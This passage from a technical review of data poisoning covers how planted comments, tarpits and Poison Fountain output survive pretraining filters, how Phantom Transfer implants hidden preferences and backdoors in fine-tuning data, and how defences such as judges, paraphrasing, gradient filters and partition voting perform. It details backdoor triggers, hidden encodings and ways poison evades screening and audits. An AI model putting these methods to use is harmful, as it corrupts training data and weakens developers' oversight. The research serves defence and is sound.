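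The filters barely distinguished planted comments from real ones. They kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. The filters evaluate a whole page, and most of the page is an article that the attacker didn't write.

This also explains why clever wording helped so little. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 rewrote comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed, but their survival rate did not rise significantly. False comments already passed easily on good pages. One page scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic despite a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia.

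Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately from articles. Some pipelines already filter parts of a page. For example, the pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) removes bad lines where possible instead of rejecting whole documents, although its purpose is to save good text on messy pages.

Advertisements turned out not to give attackers a way to put text into training data. An advertiser can place text on thousands of sites without asking their owners, but Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose contents never became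 part of the page's text. The little text that did appear came from the advertising system, not advertisers.

### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. They pretrained models of five sizes on Dolma 3 web text with different amounts of poison, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations (instruction tuning). They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without poison favoured the attacker's company 51% to 57% of the time. The next table shows how many percentage points the poison added.

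| Parameters | 0.001% poison, pretrained | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, pretrained | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining on the comments clearly biased every model, but instruction tuning removed most of the bias in the larger ones. These comments were formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily find. Comments without the user and assistant labels biased the pretrained models about as much, but after instruction tuning they had almost no effect on the two largest models.

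The amounts of poison were also large. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% is roughly 10,000 comments. At the measured survival rates, an attacker would have to comment on at least 260,000 pages to get that many into a corpus. The attack therefore seems to take a lot of work for a small change in opinion that later training mostly removes. However, the test measured only a preference between two answers, and the backdoors of Hu and colleagues survived later training on clean data.

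Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how rewriting affects poisoned data, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What had to survive | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
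| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting nearly eliminated poison that depended on exact characters. It was much less effective against poison that depended on meaning, as one would expect from a paraphrase. Even in the third case, the harmful answers survived without their trigger 70% of the time, which would break the backdoor but leave harmful text in the corpus.

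### Deliberately wrong code and text

Some opponents of AI already run poisoning tools. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that generates code and text containing deliberate errors. Website owners can set up their sites to send its output to AI companies' crawlers. The researchers collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and had three people check a sample of 322 for errors.

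Of the 164 code samples, 109 (66.5%) were defective. One program, for example, had two branches swapped, so it stored nothing when there was something to store. Of the text samples, 69.6% contained errors. For example, a sports report mentioned a team called the Fort Worth Astros, which does not exist.

The researchers ran the Poison Fountain code through the pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of models for programming. The pipeline removes near-duplicates and files that are automatically generated or oddly formatted. It kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. The filters didn't pick out the faulty programs either, since 65.2% of the audited code that passed was defective. StarCoder2 takes its data from code repositories, so this result matters only if someone uploads the poisoned code to one.

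The text did worse, but its survival varied enormously between pipelines. C4 is an older web corpus with simple rules about lines and punctuation.

| Material | DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |

The pipelines removed the text because of its numbers and symbols, not its errors. Most of it imitates technical documentation, which is full of both, and the rule that most words must contain a letter accounted for 97.2% of removals. FineWeb's filters removed an even larger share of real documentation.

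This protection is accidental, and developers have good reasons to give it up. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the data for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection. The standard rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the web text on mathematics, code and science in its final dataset, so Reflection first sorted pages by subject and then wrote separate filters for each subject. Similar changes to FineWeb's pipeline would probably let in more of Poison Fountain's text.

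So far, little of this material seems to have reached public archives. Zhang and colleagues found 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl data from the first half of 2026, all from the developer's own site. Commercial crawlers may have collected more, but their operators don't publish what they store. The errors also lack the coordination that makes poison effective. Each error the reviewers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses, so training on these responses would not repeat the same false claim. The researchers did not train a model on the output, so its effect is unknown.

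### Nonsense in a tidy format

Zhang and colleagues also tested crawler tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. They are mainly meant to waste the crawler's time, but the pages can end up in training data. None of the three text pipelines kept more than 6.7% of the pages from either of two tarpits, Nepenthes and Iocaine. Iocaine's pages contain little except titles and links. Nepenthes strings words together according to how often they follow each other in real text, so short phrases look normal but the text as a whole makes no sense.

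A third tarpit, built by a blogger, generates similar nonsense, yet 69.1% of its archived pages passed FineWeb's filters and 63.6% passed C4's. To find out why, the researchers copied its page layout, filled it with nonsense based on 19th-century scientific prose, and changed one feature at a time.

| Change to the page | Survives FineWeb | Survives C4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 49.2% |
| No punctuation at the end of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% |
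| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| No common words such as "the" | 4.2% | 49.2% |
| 60 links instead of 5 | 91.9% | 28.6% |

The text in every row was equally meaningless. Even C4's 49.2% has little to do with meaning, because C4 rejected about half the pages for using blocked words when discussing sexual selection in animals.

DCLM-Baseline's learned classifier did better here and rejected every page in the original layout. Earlier steps in the pipeline had removed all of Iocaine's lists of links before they reached the classifier, but when the researchers gave it those lists directly, it rated 89.7% of them good enough to keep. A learned classifier can be badly wrong about text unlike its training examples, so the pipeline still needs the simple rules that run before it.

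At least one tarpit page has reached a released training corpus. Two of the crawls behind FineWeb together contained 36 pages from the Nepenthes maze, and the researchers found one of them in the finished dataset. It includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. The measured survival rate of 3% predicts about one surviving page out of 36. Poison Fountain could not have appeared in this search because FineWeb's data ended in June 2025, before the service existed.

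### How filtering changes the poison rate

Filtering can raise the poison rate even while it removes most of the poison. If a share p of the documents is poisoned, and the filter keeps a share s of the poison and a share u of everything else, the new poison rate is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × u)

When poison is rare, this is approximately p × s/u, so the ratio s/u shows how much filtering concentrates or dilutes the poison. The table gives this ratio, calculated from the survival rates Zhang and colleagues measured, first relative to all crawled pages and then relative to only those that passed the language filter.

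| Planted text and pipeline | Planted text kept | All pages kept | Ratio | English pages kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain, FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% | 1.5 | 33.2% | 0.4 |
| Poison Fountain, C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% | 3.3 | 46.8% | 1.1 |
| Blogger's tarpit, FineWeb | 69.1% | 8.7% | 7.9 | 33.2% | 2.1 |
| Blogger's tarpit, C4 | 63.6% | 15.3% | 4.2 | 46.8% | 1.4 |
| Nepenthes maze, FineWeb | 3.0% | 8.7% | 0.3 | 33.2% | 0.1 |

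The first set of ratios is correct but easy to misread. Much of the increase comes from discarding other languages, because only 28.1% of the sampled pages were in English, while almost all of the planted text was. The English share also varies between samples. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of Common Crawl documents pass FineWeb's English filter. With that figure, the first ratio for Poison Fountain would be about 1.0 for FineWeb and 2.7 for C4.

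The English-only ratios are a better measure of the quality checks. By that measure, FineWeb's filters reduce the share of Poison Fountain text, and C4's leave it about the same. Both increase the share of the blogger's nonsense, although that result comes from only 55 distinct pages. For code, where language isn't an issue, the ratio is 0.99.

Despite the favourable overall figure for FineWeb, its filters kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text written as technical documentation but only 0.3% of real documentation. At those rates, filtering would raise the poisoned share of the documentation about fivefold, but this estimate is rough because only about six real documents survived.

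Too few documents survived DCLM-Baseline's filtering to calculate a useful ratio, but its classifier alone would have kept 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text and 11.2% of real English pages, a ratio of 3.8. The learned classifier behind the FineWeb-Edu dataset gave Poison Fountain text an average score of 1.21 and ordinary FineWeb text 1.14. *GneissWeb* (2025) explains that FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score at least 3, so that difference would hardly matter in practice.

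Repeating high-quality pages can concentrate poison further. If a poisoned page reached the top 5% in the Dolma 3 example, the model would train on it seven times. Thirty-six such pages would supply 252 copies, though nobody has shown that repeated copies poison a model as effectively as 252 different documents.

### Automated curation of images

Developers also curate images automatically. The developers of the image model DINOv2 started with trusted collections and searched 1.2 billion web images for ones that looked similar. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) proposes checking the results of such pipelines with a poison detector. A pretrained network, ImageBind, turns each image into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier uses to label the image normal or poisoned.

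The classifier learned from up to 500 images, about half of them altered with a method that changes pixels to mislead an image model. The best version correctly classified all the remaining images from that set and also did well on two collections of faces, but these tests all used the same kind of alteration. When Gupta and Passerone tried two other kinds, with 100 images each, the detectors did well on one and worse on the other, which makes the smallest change that will fool a model.

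About half the images in the main tests were poisoned, whereas a real web collection might contain a handful among millions. The alterations came from evasion attacks, and the tests measured only whether the detector flagged them. The method looks useful against a known attack, but these results are weak evidence that it would protect against a new one.

Choosing data by its resemblance to a reference set creates a separate privacy risk. *Curation Leaks* (2026) describes attacks that reveal which private examples guided the selection. An attacker who sees the scores or the selected documents can identify these examples without changing any data, but one who sees only the finished model must first plant poisoned examples.

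### What checks on form can detect

Format checks work well against poison that looks strange. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes text that teaches a language model a secret response, so that a dataset's owners can prove a company trained on their data. The researchers did not try to make this text look natural, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every example as low quality.

Filters are far less useful when poison resembles the text around it. Zhang and colleagues tested three published attacks that are known to change a model's behaviour: a backdoor in film reviews, one in code, and one that makes a chatbot answer harmful requests. Across all the filters and pipelines, the survival rates of poisoned documents and their clean originals never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Some of the poison survived more often than the originals because it replaced a short refusal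 with a long, fluent answer.

More accurate quality classifiers would not necessarily close this gap. Reflection tested several on a small set of pages chosen to be difficult. DCLM-Baseline's classifier had an AUC of 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's had 0.52, little better than guessing, while Reflection's own had 0.91. But Reflection's classifier was trained on a language model's judgements of quality, and a fluent page with one false fact may still look excellent to such a model.

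Asking language models to look for errors directly gave mixed results. When Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human reviewers, the best model agreed with the humans on 80% of documents. The published rates imply that it caught about 79% of the defective documents and wrongly flagged about 18% of the sound ones, so a developer who used it to filter a whole corpus might lose nearly a fifth of the good text.

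Running code and checking facts against reliable sources should find more of these errors, but would take much more work per document. These checks still would not reliably stop a backdoor, because an attacker can plant one without making false statements.

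## Screening and rewriting fine-tuning data for language models

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining corpora. Alpaca, a widely used set of prompts and answers, has 52,000 examples, so a developer can use a language model to check the meaning of each one. Careful screening matters at this stage because Souly and colleagues found that fewer than 100 poisoned examples can install a backdoor.

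### The main checks

A word-frequency comparison looks for words that are suspiciously common. For each word w, the developer calculates

ratio(w) = share of w in the suspect data / share of w in a reference dataset

and removes every example that contains a word with a ratio above some threshold. If an odd trigger word makes up 0.05% of the suspect text and 0.001% of the reference text, its ratio is 50, while "the" will have a ratio close to 1. A small constant added to the bottom prevents division by zero.

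A language-model judge can first read a sample of the data and describe anything that looks like an attack, then check every example against that description. A developer who already knows about a particular attack can write the description instead.

Paraphrasing uses another model to rewrite every answer, poisoned or not, in the hope of keeping the meaning while removing any wording that carries the attack. A trained poison classifier needs verified examples of poison, as SAGE does for images. Gradient and influence filters measure how each example would change the model, so they can flag text that looks harmless.

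### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it, is hard to detect by checking the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told one model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes took on the trait. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and researchers have also found it in small open models.

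This was limited as an attack because few developers fine-tune on lists of arbitrary numbers, and the effect almost vanished when the teacher and student came from different model families. *Phantom Transfer* adapted the idea to ordinary prompts and found that the effect could then transfer between families.

### The Phantom Transfer experiment

The researchers took Alpaca's prompts and had a teacher model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, write new answers. They instructed the teacher to be brief and to love one of four arbitrarily chosen targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that GPT-5.1-mini rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining data looked like training in brevity. For example, the teacher answered a prompt about what an API is with "A software intermediary."

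They fine-tuned four students on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. Each student answered 50 variants of a question such as "Name your favourite country", and the attack success rate was the share of answers that named the target. The rate averaged 51% across the 16 combinations of student and target when Gemma-3 was the teacher. It was 0.25% for students trained on answers from a teacher with no instruction to love anything.

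Some of the defences had far more information than a real developer would have. The informed judge received the target, the method, the teacher and a list of signs to look for. The informed word comparison used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, so the poison was the only difference. The classifier was trained on real poison for all four targets. Four older filters, including isolation forest, worked on numerical representations of the text. Isolation forest flags examples that a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. Random removal of 10% of the data was a control, although the paper counts it among its eleven defences.

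The table gives the attack success rate in GPT-4.1 Mini, the only student on which the researchers tried all eleven.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% | 63% |
| Random removal | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 60% |
| Word comparison | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% | 63% |
| Informed word comparison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% | 61% |
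| Judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% | 54% |
| Informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 33% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | 58% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | 57% |
| Trained classifier | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | 32% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since random removal left an average attack success rate of 56% across all four students, higher than the 51% with no defence. The informed judge's average of 48% is therefore weak evidence that it helped. Paraphrasing lowered the average to 36%, a clearer improvement, but still left the students vulnerable.

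The judges and word comparisons failed because they flagged almost none of the poisoned examples. The word comparisons flagged 4% to 5%, about the same share as they would flag in clean data, and the informed judge flagged 1.4% to 5.8%. These rates are low partly because the researchers had already used GPT-5.1-mini, the model behind the defender's judge, to vet the poison for the attacker. A different judge might have flagged more, although the attacker could presumably have vetted the data with several judges.

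The classifier had to choose between clean data and four kinds of poison. Its accuracy is given as roughly 30% in one part of the paper and 40% in another, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the Stalin data best, and the Stalin attack was the only one it stopped. This suggests that the poison leaves traces in the text, but a developer would need examples of the same attack to learn to recognise them.

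Paraphrasing was partly successful, which suggests that the preference does not depend entirely on exact wording. The researchers suspect that models learn similar associations during pretraining, linking subtle choices of wording and framing to a country or a person. They have not identified the features responsible.

### Overt attacks and the limits of the result

The same checks worked well on more obvious poison. When a backdoor relied on the inserted word "BadMagick", the ordinary versions of the word comparison and the judge both caught every poisoned example. The informed versions caught everything in a dataset designed to give a model the persona of Adolf Hitler. Another published attack used innocent-looking data about Israeli dishes. The informed judge caught all of it, but the informed word comparison caught none.

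The researchers also rebuilt two attacks that hide the answers to multiple-choice questions in harmless replies, one of them using flower names. They mixed 1,035 encoded examples from each attack with an equal number of ordinary ones. When given the code, GPT-5 removed all the encoded examples and kept all the ordinary ones. A judge can evidently recognise a hidden message if it is told what to look for and the message follows a clear rule.

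*Phantom Transfer* is a serious result for developers who rely on such checks, but its main tests favored the attacker because every example in the datasets was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the poison rate. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was about as effective as one with twice as many of each. Developers with enough trusted data can therefore weaken this attack by diluting the poison, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

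The success rate also depended on how open-ended the prompts were. It was above 50% with 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but stayed below 20% with the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts.

Success also varied unpredictably between models and targets. Among three more students the researchers tried, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12% of the time, while Gemma-4-12B named them 6% and 38% of the time. The researchers also tested 30 public figures on three sizes of Gemma-3. The share of answers naming the target rose by at least 10 percentage points for six figures in the two smaller models and for 11 in the largest. It did not rise for Pablo Picasso or George Orwell.

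The planted behaviour was mostly a preference. In a further test, a Llama model generated claims that it was conscious 56% of the time after training on poisoned data, compared with 16% after clean training. These claims are still only statements about the model itself. The researchers did not test whether the method could make a model write faulty code or leak data, and they did not ask human reviewers to look for the poison.

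An ordinary accuracy test might have raised suspicion. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, after training on Gemma-3's clean answers, but only 23% to 36% after training on its poisoned ones. The drop was smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, from 70% to between 56% and 63%. But a developer would not have a clean version of the dataset for comparison, and might blame the lower score on the very short answers.

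### Auditing the finished model

A developer can also audit a model after training. The researchers tried three kinds of audit on models with a planted pro-Reagan bias. Petri, an automated tool, uses one language model to question the audited model and another to judge the conversation. Pre-fill audits supply the beginning of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it. Direct questioning asks the model what its favourite thing is or where its loyalty lies. In the pre-fill and direct-questioning audits, GPT-5 judged whether something was wrong.

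The researchers also audited models trained on a backdoor version of the attack, which made them favour Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of the 50,000 training examples for this version were clean, and neither screening by the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the backdoor. The table shows how often direct questioning flagged a model.

| Planted behaviour | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 | Unpoisoned Gemma-3 |
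|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love of Reagan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Reagan triggers love of Catholicism | 20% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 10% |

Direct questioning detected the plain preference every time, though it rarely identified the problem. GPT-5's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1 and never in those of GPT-4.1 Mini. The other three students had no unpoisoned version for comparison, so the evidence is strongest for Gemma-3. Petri did no better than chance. On its ten-point scale for models that need attention, the poisoned models scored 6.2 to 7.8 with its standard instructions, and the unpoisoned one scored 6.4.

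The backdoor was much harder to find because the auditor did not know the trigger. Direct questioning never identified it as a backdoor, even in Gemma-3, where the questioning often raised an alarm. An audit can therefore warn a developer about a model that openly misbehaves, but like any other test, it has difficulty detecting a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. It also comes after the developer has paid for training, and does not show which examples to remove.

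### Filtering by loss

A simpler alternative to reading the text is to discard the examples with the highest loss, which are the ones the model predicts least well. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tested this in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* on poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic. They trained Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and removed the half with the highest loss. This removed 48% of the poison, about the same as removing half the examples at random.

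The remaining 5,000 examples would include about 52 of the 100 poisoned ones, so the poison rate would rise slightly, to 1.04%. Al Mamun and colleagues suspect that the poisoned examples did not stand out because the model had already learned how to refuse during safety training and only had to learn a new situation in which to do it.

### GradSentry

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look at the shape of each example's gradient instead of the size of its loss. They calculate the gradient for the model's final layer, which turns its internal numbers into predictions of the next token. This gradient is a large matrix, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions of change, each with a strength σ. GradSentry takes the 16 strongest, converts them into shares p(j) = σ(j) / Σσ, and calculates

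score = −Σ p(j) × log p(j) / log 16

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. For example, with four directions, and log 4 in place of log 16, strengths of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give a score of 0.12, while 40, 30, 20 and 10 give 0.92. The researchers expected poisoned examples to score higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from each one, which spreads the change over more directions. GradSentry plots all the scores and puts its threshold in the valley between the low-scoring and high-scoring groups. If there is no clear valley, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

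The tests of GradSentry used four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each, 10% of them poisoned. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, words in several parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. Without a defence, the attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate fell to zero. It also found every poisoned example at poison rates from 1% to 90%.

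The filter removed few clean examples from three of the four datasets. On the fourth, WebQA, only 54% to 58% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it discarded about 11% of a completely clean version. The check takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a dataset the size of Alpaca would take 17 to 43 minutes.

Catching every poisoned example may not have been necessary here. GraCeFul, an earlier filter that clusters gradients, missed 35 to 39 of the 340 poisoned examples in WebQA, and the attacks still failed completely.

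Zhao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew the method and the threshold rule. This attacker added ordinary sentences to the prompts and put part of the correct answer before the malicious text to make the gradient look more normal. GradSentry still caught everything. But the attacker kept the same trigger and the same malicious ending used in all the other attacks, an invitation to click on a link. This ending is unrelated to the question and easy to search for once someone notices it. The main version of *Phantom Transfer* has no trigger and no fixed response, so these results give little reason to expect GradSentry to stop it.

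### Searching for examples that resemble known harm

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, ask whether an example pushes a model in the same direction as known harmful answers. Their method compresses each gradient into two short lists of numbers per layer, u and v. The similarity of a training example and a harmful answer is

similarity = Σ (u · u′) × (v · v′)

summed over the layers, with the primes marking the harmful answer. This gives the similarity of the compressed gradients without rebuilding them. The researchers used only the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and processed all 939,343 examples of the Tulu 3 fine-tuning set in about an hour on eight processors.

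They compared these examples with 43,469 unsafe responses, removed the 20% that were most similar, and trained other models on the rest. They tested safety with a standard attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The table gives the attack's success rate and includes a comparison in which a language-model judge removed the 20% of examples it rated least safe.

| Trained model | All data | Filtered by judge | Filtered by gradient |
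|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter helped every model, with little loss of ability on most other tests, while the judge made almost no difference. The paper's best result, a reduction of up to 22%, is relative and equals about 11 percentage points. Some of the removed examples were arithmetic stories and records of failed computer programs, which a safety judge would have no reason to flag. The researchers do not claim that these features caused the harm.

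Nobody planted the harmful examples in Tulu 3, so this experiment shows that the filter can find accidental damage but doesn't test it against an attacker. A second experiment is closer to poisoning. Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, even though the code contains no generally harmful statements. The researchers compared 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with harmful answers from models that already showed this behavior. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

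Reddy and colleagues suggest using the method to screen data before training and to investigate a model afterwards. The second use fits the code experiment better, because the defender already had examples of the bad behaviour. A developer screening for a hidden preference would first have to guess which preference to look for.

### Combining influence with checks on meaning

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, combine both approaches to protect models that summarise documents. They fine-tune a model on the suspect data, estimate each example's influence on 1,000 clean documents, and flag the 20% with the most influence. They then check the flagged examples for summaries that reverse the document's sentiment, contradict its facts, contain toxic language or describe demographic groups unequally, and treat any example with one of these faults as poison.

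The tests covered nine models and six collections of documents. With 10% poison, precision ranged from 86% to 96% and recall from 84% to 94%. Only 71% to 86% of the poison was among the suspects, so these recall figures cannot refer to all of it. If they refer only to the poison among the suspects, the method found about 60% to 80% of all the poison.

When an attacker spread the poison evenly over examples of high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The share of all poison found was probably much lower, because many low-influence examples would never reach the checks on meaning. The checks also match the four aims the researchers gave their attackers. They work because a poisoned summary visibly disagrees with its document, whereas the answers in *Phantom Transfer* are mostly correct.

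For developers who receive a finished model without its data, Thota and Nilizadeh propose an audit. They make small changes to a document's opening sentences, such as swapping in synonyms, and measure how much more often the summary leaves those sentences out:

score = (omission rate after changes − normal omission rate) / normal omission rate

A model that omits 5% of opening sentences normally and 20% after the changes scores 3, the average for clean models. Poisoned models scored between 8.2 and 10.9, and a threshold of 7.5 separated the two groups perfectly.

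The attackers who tried to adapt still scored at least 8.1. They varied the poison or moved the changes to other parts of the document, but did not train the model to stay stable when its input changed. Someone who publishes a poisoned model controls its training and could train it this way.

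## Training methods that limit what poison can do

Filters can miss poison that attackers design to look clean. Some training methods limit how much poison can change the model once it is in the training data. The strongest are certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the result by more than a stated amount. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, including those an adaptive attacker might design.

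### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a certified defence that never looks for poison. It has three steps:

1. Split the data. A hash function, which turns any example into a fixed number, assigns each training example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
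2. Train one model on each part.
3. Take a vote. Every model classifies the new input, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to whichever class comes first in a fixed order.

Each example is assigned to a part based on that example alone, so adding or removing one example changes one part, one model and at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, so the developer sorts each part and fixes the random seed. Otherwise a model could change for reasons unrelated to its data.

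Suppose 100 models vote on an email, and 70 choose "ham" and 30 "spam". Each poisoned training email can turn at most one ham vote into a spam vote, which narrows the gap of 40 by two. After 19 poisoned emails, ham still leads by 51 to 49. After 20, the vote is tied at 50 to 50. The result therefore survives any 20 added or removed emails if ties go to ham, and any 19 if ties go to spam. In general, the number of changes a vote survives is

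(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

where the runner-up gets one extra vote if it would win a tie. Altering an existing email counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may land in another. This vote would survive nine or ten altered emails.

A developer normally has only the possibly poisoned dataset, but the proof can start from it too. If no set of 19 changes to that dataset can overturn the vote, then removing an attacker's 19 emails cannot either, so training on the clean data would have produced the same answer.

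The proof also covers backdoors if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data, as stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023). The condition is needed because the vote guarantees only the answer that those models would have given.

### What the vote costs

A vote among k models can withstand at most k/2 changes to the training data, so a strong guarantee needs many models. But each extra model leaves less data for the others. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives how many training images can be added or removed with half of all test images still guaranteed a correct answer.

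| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Voting works well for digits. Models trained on only 20 images each are right about half the time, but their combined vote is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee got weaker with more models, because poorly trained models disagree and the gap in votes shrinks. A single modern network reaches about 94% on CIFAR-10, so the developer gives up more than 20 points of accuracy for protection against nine poisoned images, when common attacks on this dataset use 500.

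Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and each needs labels only for its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.0% accurate and withstood 392 flipped labels.

The amount of poison a dataset can tolerate therefore depends heavily on how few examples a model needs. Wang and Feizi suggest setting the number of models to the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples one good model needs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection when the models learn as efficiently as possible. Refinements such as the one in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which reuses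 each example in several models, improve the guarantee.

Ordinary data cleaning could help here, because models need fewer examples when the labels are right. In the earlier calculation based on Angluin and Laird's formula, 200 examples were enough with perfect labels, compared with 13,000 when 10% of labels were wrong. A dataset of 130,000 examples would then support 650 models with perfect labels instead of 10 with the noisy ones, and it could tolerate at most 325 poisoned examples instead of 5. Real datasets would probably gain much less, since the formula describes an idealised learner.

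Wang and Feizi tested the method on 1.28 million ImageNet photos from 1,000 classes, with each photo shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with a single model to 35.9% with three and 18.3% with 16. They used narrower networks as the number of networks grew, which cut total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9. But classifying 50,000 images took up to eight times as long, because every model had to vote on each one.

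Sixteen models can guarantee protection against at most eight changes, but in practice they resisted more. With 32 poisoned images and a large black square as the trigger, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time against one model and 22.5% against 16. With 3,843 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, using 16 models instead of one cut the success rate from 80.9% to 2.1%. But with 128 poisoned images and the large square, the attack still succeeded 83.5% of the time against 16 models.

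Wang and Feizi explain that attacks often fail when the dataset shrinks, even if the poison rate stays the same. If 32 poisoned images are divided among 16 models, each model gets about two, which may be too few to teach it a trigger. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the rate for some backdoors. Splitting the dataset reduces that number for each model, while adding more data does not.

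### A limit on the damage after filtering

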